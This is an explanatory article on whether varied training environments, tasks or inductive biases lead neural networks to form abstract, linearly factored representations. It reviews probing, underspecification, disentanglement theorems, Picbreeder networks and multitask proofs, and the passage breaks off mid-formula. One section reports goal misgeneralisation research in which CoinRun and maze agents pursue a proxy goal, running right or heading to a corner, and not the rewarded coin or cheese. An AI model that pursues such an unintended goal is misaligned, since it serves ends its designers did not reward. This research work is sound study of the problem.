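# Do learning systems need rich training environments to form abstract representations?

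## What do "abstract representation", "rich environment" and "underspecified problem" mean?

An abstract representation is an internal code, in an artificial neural network or a brain, that represents a property of the world in the same way across situations, so what the learner learns about that property in one situation carries over to others. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience study these codes because they would help explain generalisation, the ability to handle cases that training did not include. A common conjecture is that abstract representations result from varied training, because a learner that faces enough different situations or tasks cannot rely on rules that fit only a few cases. Rival explanations are biases built into the learner and experience that it generates for itself.

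The systems discussed here learn in several ways. Much of the theory concerns supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In next-token prediction, the basic training method of large language models, a network learns to predict the next item in a sequence, which may be a fragment of a word or a move in a game. In self-play, an agent's opponents, partners or tasks come from itself or copies of itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned this way.

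### Representations and latent factors

A neural network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity the input produces across the network's units, with one number for each unit. In a layer of 100 units, each input corresponds to a point in a 100-dimensional space, so studying the layer's representations means studying how these points are arranged.

Latent factors are the causes of a network's inputs that the network does not observe directly. A photograph of a banana consists of many thousands of pixel values, but they depend on a handful of latent factors: the kind of fruit, the lighting, the angle and the ripeness. Ripeness looks different in different fruit, so no fixed pattern of pixels corresponds to it. Suppose someone fits a simple readout to a network's activity to separate ripe bananas from unripe ones, then applies the same readout to mangos. If the network encodes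 ripeness the same way for all fruit, the readout works without retraining. If "ripe banana" and "ripe mango" are unrelated patterns, it fails, even though the network may distinguish all four combinations of fruit and ripeness perfectly.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, also use the fruit example. They define an abstract representation geometrically, as one that encodes each latent factor linearly and roughly at right angles to the others. "Linearly" means that a weighted sum of the units' activities, plus a constant, recovers the factor. This can be written x = Az + b, where z is the activity, x is the list of latent factors, b is the list of constants, and each row of the matrix A holds the weights for one factor. When the rows are close to perpendicular, changing the kind of fruit barely changes the estimate of ripeness.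 With two fruits and two states of ripeness, the four activity patterns form a rectangle, in which the side from unripe to ripe banana is parallel to the side from unripe to ripe mango. Machine learning researchers often call such a representation "disentangled" or "factorised".

Whether a representation is abstract is a separate question from whether a person can interpret it. A human-interpretable feature is a unit, or a direction in the space of activity, whose meaning someone can name by looking at the inputs that activate it. A unit that responds only to unripe mangos is easy to name, but a network made of such units has no abstract code for ripeness, because its mango units and banana units share nothing. An abstract representation whose points form a rectangle keeps that shape after any rotation, even though the rotation can leave every unit responding to a mixture of factors. Vafidis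 and colleagues found such mixed units in networks that generalised very well.

They also call their abstract representations "world models", but abstraction and world modeling are different things. In reinforcement learning, a world model usually means a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A table that lists the outcome of every move in every position of a small game is a perfect world model with no abstraction. A network can also encode an object's position abstractly without encoding where a push would move it. Vafidis and colleagues trained their networks to classify noisy signals, and the networks' outputs did not change the world that produced those signals.

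### Tests for abstraction

The basic tool is the linear probe, a linear readout trained to predict a variable from a network's activity while the network stays fixed. If the probe succeeds on new examples of the same kinds, the variable can be read from the activity, but this does not show that the representation is abstract. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a small network trained on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four, most of them meaningless, and linear probes on the last hidden layer could read out all 35, with an average accuracy of 0.96.

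Their stricter test trains the probe under some conditions and tests it under conditions that the probe has never seen. This is the mango test, formally called cross-condition generalisation. In the digit network, only odd against even and small against large passed, the two splits that the network had been trained to make. Bernardi and colleagues found the same gap when they recorded neurons in monkeys that had to keep track of which of two unannounced sets of rules applied. Just after an image appeared, a decoder could read the current set of rules from one region of prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9, but cross-condition generalisation there was at chance.

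Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, express the geometry as a single number. Take squares and circles in red and blue. Subtract the network's average activity for red circles from its average activity for red squares, and the result is an arrow, u_red, that points from "circle" to "square" among red shapes. The blue shapes give a second arrow, u_blue. The abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between them:

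α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖)

A score of 1 means the arrows are parallel, and 0 means shape is encoded in unrelated directions for the two colours. The score, α, predicts how well a probe transfers between colours. Under mild assumptions, a probe trained on red shapes and re-centred on the blue ones misclassifies a blue shape with probability about Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ), where σ is the spread of the blue activity along the probe's direction and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the blue arrow is four times as long as σ, the error is about 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0.

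So abstraction comes in degrees. When Yang and colleagues tracked α in an image network as it learned from pictures of simple three-dimensional scenes, α did not rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1. Whether a network counts as having formed an abstraction also depends on how strict the test is. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, use a lenient test and a severe one. In the lenient test, a classifier learns a category in one half of the space of latent factors and then has to apply it in the other half. In the severe test, a linear readout has to recover the exact value of a factor in the untrained half, so even small distortions of the geometry lower its score. The claim that a network formed an abstraction can therefore mean rather different things in different papers.

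Another approach is to feed two networks the same inputs and compute a similarity score, which measures whether inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. Agreement between networks that trained separately suggests that both picked up structure from the world rather than from the accidents of their own training. Vafidis and colleagues link their work to a conjecture of this kind, the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, and propose that similar tasks drive networks to converge. The score is only indirect evidence of abstraction, because two networks may agree by relying on the same superficial feature. Some scores also count two representations as identical whenever a linear map turns one into the other. Such a map can change the angles between directions, so those scores can't be used to tell whether the factors sit at right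 angles.

### What a probe cannot show

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) lists among the standing criticisms of probing that it is correlational. A probe can detect information in a network's activity even if no later computation uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives "leftover" information from earlier stages of processing as one example.

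*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives an example of information that can be read from a network's activity but isn't used. The image network in the study counts black shapes on a grid and keeps a separate vector of activity for each square of the image. In its final layers, a linear probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the vectors of squares that held a shape. But when Huang and Chang copied those vectors from a run on one image into a run on another image with a different count, the network's answer did not change. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, yet copying a single vector could flip the answer from 1 to 2. The experiment covered one network and 20 pairs of toy images, but a single clear case is enough to show that readable information isn't necessarily used.

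The problem also arises outside counting. In an experiment on sentences, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes for properties such as tense did about equally well whether or not the network's task required the property. Sampling noise may be part of the reason. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that, because of this noise, even a direction the network doesn't use has a small correlation with the target variable, which a loosely fitted probe can exploit.

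Intervening on a system can test whether it uses the information a probe finds. Amnesic probing, for example, deletes that information and measures how the system's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), experiments of this type showed that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the information matters to the task. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that no linear readout can recover, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes.

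Cross-condition generalisation shares the main weakness of ordinary decoding, since it too is a readout from outside. Some evidence suggests that it is more closely related to behaviour. When the monkeys made errors, the cross-condition score for the current set of rules fell by 0.07 to 0.11 in all three brain areas that Bernardi and colleagues recorded. Ordinary decoding fell by 0.05 to 0.07, which was not significant, but its measurements were much noisier, so the contrast is weaker than the difference in significance suggests.

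### Kinds of richness

Environment richness is the variety that a learner meets in training. Writers use the term for at least four different quantities, the simplest of which is the number of situations. Experimenters can vary this number with procedural generation, which builds new levels or worlds at random from a set of rules. For example, they can train one agent on a few hundred levels of a game such as CoinRun and another on many thousands.

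Coverage is the share of the world's possible states and moves that the training experience includes, and it can be low even when there are many examples. Vafidis and colleagues varied it by correlating the two latent factors behind their inputs. At a perfect correlation, all the examples fall on one line through the space of possibilities, and generalisation to the rest of the space dropped sharply. Generalisation hardly suffered at correlations up to 0.97, so a few unusual combinations of the factors seem to have been enough.

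An environment can also be rich in tasks or goals. Johnston and Fusi drew their stimuli from the same space throughout and changed only how many yes-or-no questions a network had to answer about each one. The representation collapsed onto a line when there was one question, but a two-dimensional abstract structure began to appear when there were two.

Finally, sensory realism is how closely the learner's observations resemble those of a body in the physical world, in their detail, noise and number of senses. In *Learning Abstract Representations through Lossy Compression of Multi-Modal Signals*, Wilmot, Baldassarre and Triesch (2021) gave a simulated robot vision and proprioception, the sense of its own posture. A network that had to compress both streams tended to keep the information they shared and lose what was in only one. Wilmot and colleagues call the result abstract in the looser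 sense that it leaves out detail, which doesn't imply a geometry of straight lines and right angles.

An environment can easily be high in one of these quantities and low in another. Chess has few rules and almost no sensory realism, but more positions than any player could visit. A photorealistic house has plenty of realism, but a robot that always crosses it by the same route gets poor coverage.

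### Underspecified problems

The case for variety starts from the fact that most training problems have more than one solution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain, even with the model design and training data fixed. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. For instance, x + y = 10 has endless solutions and gives no reason to prefer 5 and 5 over 9 and 1. Held-out testing can't separate the predictors because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples. Inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well, determines the outcome.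 It can include something as arbitrary as the random seed that sets the network's starting weights.

Some of the tied solutions rely on a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but uses a feature that fails elsewhere. If the problem is underspecified, a predictor without the shortcut would have scored just as well, and retrained copies disagree. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same pipelines repeatedly with arbitrary changes, such as a new random seed, in computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Predictors with matching test scores behaved differently on stress tests, which are inputs designed to expose the rule a predictor follows. Shortcuts can also arise without underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had made around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried real information about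 the diagnosis in those images, so the best-scoring predictor had to use it, and every retrained copy would probably share the flaw.

In the fruit example, likewise, one shared code for ripeness and a patchwork of separate rules for each fruit can earn identical scores on the training set. Variety could help separate them, since each new fruit, combination or question rules out the solutions that fail on it. D'Amour and colleagues attribute underspecified failures to training data with too little information to distinguish the candidate solutions, which is close to saying that the data cover too few cases. A small experiment in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) suggests that adding tasks may also reduce the number of candidates. As a tiny network learned more logic gates in parallel (elementary true-or-false functions such as AND), the number of distinct explanations that fitted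 its internal workings fell, up to four gates, with no significant change beyond that. However, these were rival explanations of one trained network, not rival networks that solve the same problem, so the experiment supports the point only by analogy.

The conjecture about variety contains two claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The first is that richness is necessary, meaning that a learner will not form abstract representations without enough variety of some stated kind. A learner that forms them in a poor environment would refute this. The second is that richness is sufficient, meaning that enough variety produces abstract representations whatever the learner's inductive bias. This would be refuted by a learner that masters a varied environment with a set of separate rules.

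## Why can a learner succeed at its task without forming an abstraction?

Training normally scores a network only on its outputs, so a network that uses a shared code for ripeness can get the same score as one that uses separate rules for each fruit.

For almost any task, many different networks give the same answers. A simple example is a network with two linear layers, in which the first layer turns an input s into activity z = Ws and the second turns that activity into an output Vz. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W with MW and V with VM⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because VM⁻¹MWs = VWs. The two networks agree on every possible input, including inputs absent from training, but the activity is now Mz instead of z. If z encoded ripeness and kind of fruit along perpendicular directions, M can make those directions nearly parallel.

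In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) calls this kind of freedom "gauge ambiguity", after the physicists' term for differences in description that have no observable effect. Thomas argues that this ambiguity systematically leads networks trained only to fit data to form disorganised representations. The paper is purely theoretical, though, and the fact that training permits a bad representation doesn't show that it will produce one.

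When many solutions fit the same task, the one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, which comes from its architecture, training algorithm and random starting weights. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that representations that encode each regularity once and keep independent factors apart are rare among all those that solve a given problem. A learner that picked a solution at random would almost never find one, but training doesn't pick at random, and a strong enough bias can lead to a rare solution. A learner can therefore succeed without forming an abstraction, but how often this happens depends on the learner and its data.

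### Two worlds with the same data

The problem is most severe in unsupervised learning, where the learner gets observations without answers or rewards. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that such a learner cannot identify the latent factors behind its observations without inductive biases.

Suppose that two latent factors generate a set of images, an object's height x₁ and its brightness x₂. They vary independently, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new factors by rotating the old ones through 45 degrees:

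y₁ = (x₁ + x₂) / √2
y₂ = (x₂ − x₁) / √2

Each new factor has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for Gaussian variables like these means they are independent. So y₁ and y₂ have the same joint distribution as x₁ and x₂. Geometrically, the points form a round cloud, which looks the same after a rotation.

For any process that draws images from height and brightness, a second process could start from y₁ and y₂, which are each a blend of the two, convert them back into height and brightness, and draw the same images with the same frequencies. A representation that separates the factors of one process mixes those of the other, and a learner that sees only the images has no evidence about which process produced them.

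*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the result holds even with infinite data, so more data would not help. Trying to cover more combinations of the factors' values would not help either, because the factors in the theorem are independent, so every combination already occurs.

The general proof reduces other distributions to the Gaussian case. It converts each factor to its percentile, and then to the matching value of a standard normal distribution. It rotates the result so that every new factor depends on every old one, then reverses the two conversions. The new factors have the same distribution as the original ones. Infinitely many rotations work, so there are infinitely many alternative sets of factors.

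The theorem is about disentanglement, which is stricter than abstraction in the geometric sense. Locatello and colleagues call a representation disentangled if changing one factor changes only one number in it. The 45-degree rotation violates this but leaves the geometry intact, since a linear probe can still recover height as (y₁ − y₂)/√2. Destroying the geometry takes a curved transformation, such as turning each point around the centre of the cloud by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. This keeps the cloud round and its distribution the same, but the lines of equal height become spirals, and no weighted sum recovers height exactly. When the factors aren't Gaussian, the rival factors in the proof are generally already curved functions of the originals.

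Locatello and colleagues also tested six existing methods, each of which adds a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors, using six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random seeds for each setting. The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. When they took settings that had worked on one set of images and applied them to another, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% if the measure of disentanglement changed too.

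Unsupervised abstraction may still be possible despite these results. The theorem concerns arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a learner with a suitable inductive bias could exploit. They also left out learners with other clues, such as the order of events in time or the effects of their own actions.

### The coin at the end of the level

Labels and rewards add information that raw observations lack, but only about distinctions that affect the score. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The standard training run lasted 200 million time steps on 100,000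 procedurally generated levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so the agent earned the same reward whether it learned to get the coin or to go right.

Langosco and colleagues then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but its behaviour serves a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The training levels were varied, but the coin was always beside the wall, so adding more of them could not have taught the agents to distinguish the two.

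Different parts of the agent learned different shortcuts. The agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward, both built on a shared image network. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. But the actor kept going through the wall all 114 times the agent reached it. In effect, the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to keep going right. Langosco and colleagues attribute this difference to the inductive biases of the two parts.

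The experiment measured behaviour, so it does not rule out that the network represented the coin. The agent may have encoded the coin's position without using it, as Huang and Chang's counting network did with its totals. The share of coins collected can also be misleading, because the coin often lies on the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline that cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%.

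When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents were much less likely to run past it in the test, and higher shares helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and tried another remedy, spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level. An agent trained this way could cope with coins anywhere. The agents therefore needed only a little more variety, as long as it separated the coin from the end of the level.

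Experiments in mazes gave similar results. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the agent could not rely on location. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a version in which the maze's layout and size, the goal's position and the background textures all varied randomly during training. But the goal was always both yellow and a line, so none of this variation distinguished a goal of "yellow" from a goal of "line".

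### How many exceptions does it take?

A few exceptions might be enough to make a learner abandon a shortcut. Suppose an idealised learner drops a rule as soon as one training level contradicts it, and each level independently has probability p of contradicting the shortcut. The shortcut then survives N levels with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 2%, this is about 0.13 after 100 levels and 0.002 after 300.

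A shortcut can still reach a displaced goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes mazes in which the cheese has a set probability of being placed at random instead of in its usual corner, and notes that the random position may be that same corner. The shortcut reaches displaced goals more often in CoinRun. If running right collects about 55% of displaced coins, as the baseline in *CoinRun* suggests, then displacing 2% of the coins contradicts "go right" in only about 0.9% of levels. The chance that no level contradicts the shortcut therefore rises to about 0.41 after 100 levels and 0.07 after 300, though it would still be practically zero after 100,000.

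Real networks are evidently more tolerant than this. The agents that trained with 2% of coins displaced had trained on far more than 300 levels, yet displacing a larger share of the coins still improved their behaviour. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues gradually widened the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

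One likely reason is that training adjusts a network to raise its average score, which rare exceptions hardly affect. On the figures above, an agent that always runs right loses less than 1% of the available reward. It could easily gain more by learning to avoid enemies more reliably, so training puts little pressure on it to replace the shortcut. A large network can also keep the shortcut and learn the exceptions separately, which improves its score without producing a general rule.

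In reinforcement learning, an agent that runs past the coin also receives no reward and no indication of what it missed, so it can learn from the exceptions only if it sometimes reaches the coin by chance. Arguments that count how many solutions the data rule out therefore give, at best, an optimistic estimate of how quickly varied training data changes what real networks learn.

### The same picture from different networks

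Moving the coin exposes the shortcut because the two rules then lead to different behaviour. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines networks that behave almost identically on every possible input and differ only internally. Each network draws a single picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning a colour. Plotting a hidden unit's response at every pixel also produces an image.

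The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed a visitor 15 images, and the visitor chose the most appealing. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then mutated and recombined the networks that had generated them, occasionally adding new units and connections. There was no target image, but one line of descent eventually produced a picture of a skull.

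Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as a standard layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then gave a copy of that network new random weights and trained it for 100,000 iterations by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. The trained copy produced a skull that looked the same as the original.

The networks' internal representations had little in common. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. The same features served both halves of the picture, so a readout that had learned to find the left eye socket should also find the right one, as in a small version of the mango test. In the retrained network, the units formed an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the final output.

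Kumar and colleagues also varied the weights one at a time. Some weights in the evolved network changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, while those in the retrained network produced distortions that usually broke the symmetry. They found the same contrast in networks for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network only swung the stem, whereas weights in the retrained network often changed the stem, body and colour together.

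Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because information about one concept is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent interfere with one another. Its opposite, a unified factored representation, is close to an abstract one. However, Kumar and colleagues identified it from pictures of units and the effects of changing weights, not by testing probes under new conditions.

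Rotating an abstract representation can produce messy units, so messy units alone are weak evidence that a network has formed no abstraction. Kumar and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation. They redrew the activity along its main directions of variation, changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time, and repeated the training with a more conventional type of unit. The disorder remained, which makes a simple rotation unlikely, but three pictures judged by eye are a narrow basis for a general claim.

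The retraining covered every pixel, yet the networks still formed fractured representations, so complete coverage is not enough to prevent fracture in this kind of learner. But the training was very poor in tasks, because each network learned to draw only one picture. The evolved skull had a much more varied past. Symmetry entered its ancestry between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything resembled a skull, and visitors chose each intermediate picture for its own sake. One could fairly describe that history as a long series of changing goals.

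The two histories differ in other ways too. People tend to like symmetrical pictures, and the evolved networks started small and grew. In a 2011 experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, Woolley and Stanley gave NEAT finished Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had considerably more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that pursuing a fixed target is part of the problem, whatever the algorithm, but the experiment doesn't separate the influence of human taste from that of changing goals.

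### Does the result extend to large models?

Kumar and colleagues present fracture in large models as a hypothesis, supported mostly by tasks that a model can do in one context but not in another. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three tries, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. An April 2025 version of GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but failed to replace every second word in a sentence.

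We would expect such failures if a model had separate procedures for the same operation, but there are other explanations. Replacing a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, a problem that doesn't arise with a list of numbers, so the two versions of the GPT-4o task may not be equally hard. The skull example also shows how little we can infer about a model's procedures from its behaviour. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with the animals, but as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, it may have acquired either a single procedure for adding or just a better collection of separate ones.

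Large models also learn an enormous number of related tasks at once, which is their most relevant difference from the picture networks. Kumar and colleagues suggest, as future work, training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it eventually encodes their shared symmetry a single time, rather than separately for each skull. Even if this worked, they doubt that more data would fully solve the problem, because there are few examples to learn from on subjects at the edge of human knowledge.

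### Could a better bias replace variety?

Variety can favour one solution over others that score equally well, and so can a better inductive bias. Regularisation, for example, adds a term to the training score that penalises some solutions, so the score no longer depends on outputs alone. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes a regularisation term that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses patterns and reconstructs them, to encourage the kind of regular activity found in Picbreeder networks. The aim is to steer ordinary gradient descent towards unified factored representations.

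Architecture could have a similar effect. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes how much space a factored code can save in transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. Suppose the world has five parts, and tracking the state of each takes a vector of three numbers. A general code for all their joint states needs 3⁵ = 243 dimensions. If the parts are independent given what the network has observed, the network can instead keep a separate estimate for each part, in directions at right angles to those for the other parts, which takes only 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions. A network with limited room might therefore favour the factored code even without extra variety in its training environment. But the factored code loses information unless the parts are independent in this way, so the saving still depends on the environment.

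The skull experiment shows that a network may not learn a good solution even when its architecture permits one. The retrained network had the same architecture as the evolved one, including types of unit that make symmetry easy to express, but gradient descent still found a different solution. Gradient descent failed to reproduce the skull at all in three attempts on the evolved network's original, sparser wiring. Kumar and colleagues are also unsure about mixture-of-experts models, which send different inputs to different subnetworks. This division might keep different skills separate, or it might force several subnetworks to learn the same principle independently.

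A bias also has to suit the learner's environment. The agent in the yellow-line maze clearly preferred colour to shape, so it could choose between them without any extra variety, but it chose wrongly if the designer wanted it to find lines. A built-in preference for symmetry would help a network draw skulls but hinder it with handwriting. Animals may inherit well-matched biases from evolution, but the designer of an artificial learner has to know something about the relevant structure beforehand or find a learner whose preferences happen to fit. Locatello and colleagues state more generally that the model's bias has to single out a particular set of solutions, and the data have to be such that those solutions match the process that produced the data.

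## What does theory say about how many tasks or goals it takes?

Besides choosing a suitable bias, a designer can narrow the range of solutions by giving the learner more tasks. A network that has to answer several questions about each input has fewer ways to get them all right. Cao and Yamins (2024) call this idea the contravariance principle. Among networks of a fixed size, solutions to a hard task differ less from one another than solutions to an easy one. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) applies the principle to the number of tasks. Its "multitask scaling hypothesis" is that fewer representations are competent for a larger number of tasks than for a smaller number.

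Part of this follows from logic if the N tasks include the M tasks. Any network that can report both the ripeness and the kind of a fruit can report its ripeness, but one that can report ripeness can't necessarily report kind. An extra task can therefore remove solutions but never add any. How many it removes depends on the task, and a task that repeats an earlier one removes none. The number of solutions also never falls to one, however many tasks the network solves, because an invertible matrix can always transform a linear network's activity without changing its outputs. So we can't tell from the principle alone whether the remaining solutions are abstract.

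Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks that differed in architecture, training objective and data. For each pair, they measured how often the two networks placed the same photographs close together. Networks that did well on more tasks in a standard vision benchmark had more similar representations, while those of weak networks varied more. This fits the hypothesis, but the researchers sorted the networks by how many tasks they could do, not by how many they had trained on. The better networks may also have been larger or seen more data, both of which earlier studies had linked to greater similarity.

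### Locating a point with yes-or-no questions

For one class of problems, Vafidis and colleagues prove how many tasks are enough and what kind of representation results. Each problem starts from a hidden point x in a space with D dimensions, one for each latent factor. The learner receives a series of observations of x. Each observation is x plus fresh random noise, passed through a fixed function that can scramble the factors thoroughly but never maps two different points to the same output. Each task is a yes-or-no question about which side of a boundary x lies on, and the learner answers all the questions at once. The boundary is a straight line with two factors and a flat surface with more.

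The theorem is about an optimal classifier, one that outputs the correct probability of "yes" for every question, given the observations so far. The classifier's internal state must contain the best estimate of x that the observations allow if there are at least as many tasks as factors, the boundaries face enough different directions to span all D dimensions (in matrix terms, they are "full-rank"), and the noise is greater than zero.

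The proof works because a correct probability reveals a distance. A point far from a boundary gives a probability near 0 or 1, while a point on the boundary gives 0.5. Let c be an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, and let the boundary be the set of points where c · x = b. After t observations with noise of size σ, the optimal output is

Ŷ = Φ((c · μ − b)√t / σ)

where μ is the best estimate of x and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Anyone who knows σ and t can run the formula backwards and calculate c · μ, the position of the estimate along the arrow.

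Two tasks can be enough to recover the estimates of two factors, x₁ and x₂, from a classifier's outputs. Suppose the classifier has a single observation, with noise of σ = 0.2 in each factor. One task asks whether x₁ is greater than 0, and the classifier outputs 0.84. Since Φ(1) = 0.84, the estimate must lie one standard deviation above the boundary, at x₁ = 0.2. The value of x₂ is still unknown, because every point with x₁ = 0.2 gives the same output. A second task asks whether x₁ + x₂ is greater than 0. The noise in the sum is 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28, so an output of 0.96 corresponds to x₁ + x₂ = 0.5. Subtracting x₁ = 0.2 gives x₂ = 0.3.

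If the second task had been to decide whether x₁ is greater than 0.1, it would have added nothing, and neither would a hundred more tasks about x₁ alone, so only independent tasks count. The number of factors also depends on the tasks. An optimal classifier that only has to judge ripeness and kind of fruit doesn't need to encode the lighting, however much the lighting varies. Vafidis and colleagues say that the richer the set of tasks, the more finely the learner has to represent the world.

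### What more tasks and more noise add

So far, the theorem guarantees only that the information is present. It is also present in linear form if the network produces its outputs with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid closely resembles Φ, so the activity that feeds into it is already roughly proportional to distance from the boundary. In the example, measured in units of noise, the two activities would be z₁ = x₁/0.2 and z₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/0.28. Weighted sums then recover both factors:

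x₁ = 0.2z₁
x₂ = 0.28z₂ − 0.2z₁

The weights for x₁ and x₂ point in directions about 125 degrees apart, so this code is linear, but the directions are far from perpendicular. With many randomly placed boundaries, the overlaps between factors tend to cancel, and the angle approaches 90 degrees. More tasks also reduce the effect of mistakes. If a classifier is slightly suboptimal and its errors on different tasks are independent, the error in the estimate of x shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks roughly halves the error.

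The proof of right angles applies only to the activity that feeds directly into the sigmoids. In the networks that Vafidis and colleagues trained, a matrix of learned weights lies between the hidden layer and the sigmoids, so a matrix like M could again change the angles without affecting the outputs. Experiments are therefore needed to check for right angles in a hidden layer.

The noise condition matters because, without noise, an optimal classifier outputs exactly 0 or 1, which shows which side of the boundary a point is on but not how far away it is. In the example, two such outputs would only place the point somewhere in a wedge. When Vafidis and colleagues trained a network without noise, it did not develop the two-dimensional map of the factors that appeared in noisy training. Extra noise in training also improved generalisation to new regions. Networks trained on three tasks with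 more noise could generalise as well as networks trained on 12 tasks with less, even though the noisier networks' accuracy on the training tasks fell to just over 90%.

In the main simulations, they trained recurrent networks, which update an internal state with each observation, and transformers of the GPT-2 design. They then fitted a linear readout to predict both factors from the networks' activity, using three quadrants of the two-factor space, and tested it on the fourth. In the recurrent networks, the readout explained 96% of the variance in the held-out quadrant, compared with 97% for a readout fitted to all four. When they increased the number of factors, generalisation was poor with fewer tasks than factors. It improved once there were at least as many tasks as factors, gradually in recurrent networks with many factors and almost to perfection in transformers. The directions for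 different factors became nearly perpendicular in recurrent networks only when tasks greatly outnumbered factors, but in transformers they did so as soon as there were as many tasks as factors.

Ten well-chosen tasks satisfy the theorem for ten factors with two values each, even though those factors have 1,024 combinations. However, the tasks have to constrain the representation together. Vafidis and colleagues argue that this is why networks that carry out one task at a time, with a cue that signals the current task, typically don't form disentangled representations.

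### Goals that take many steps

Unlike a classifier, an agent changes its surroundings by acting. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can achieve many goals must have learned a world model. By this they mean an estimate, for every state s, action a and next state s′, of the probability P that taking a in s leads to s′. Their proof applies to worlds with a finite number of states, fixed probabilities and at least two actions, in which the agent can observe the current state and get from any state to any other.

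A goal in this setting is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals. A goal can also offer alternatives, any of which will do, and its depth is then that of the longest alternative. The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time. The theorem applies to agents that meet this standard for every goal up to depth n, where n is greater than 1. From the choices of such an agent, one can calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability whose error satisfies

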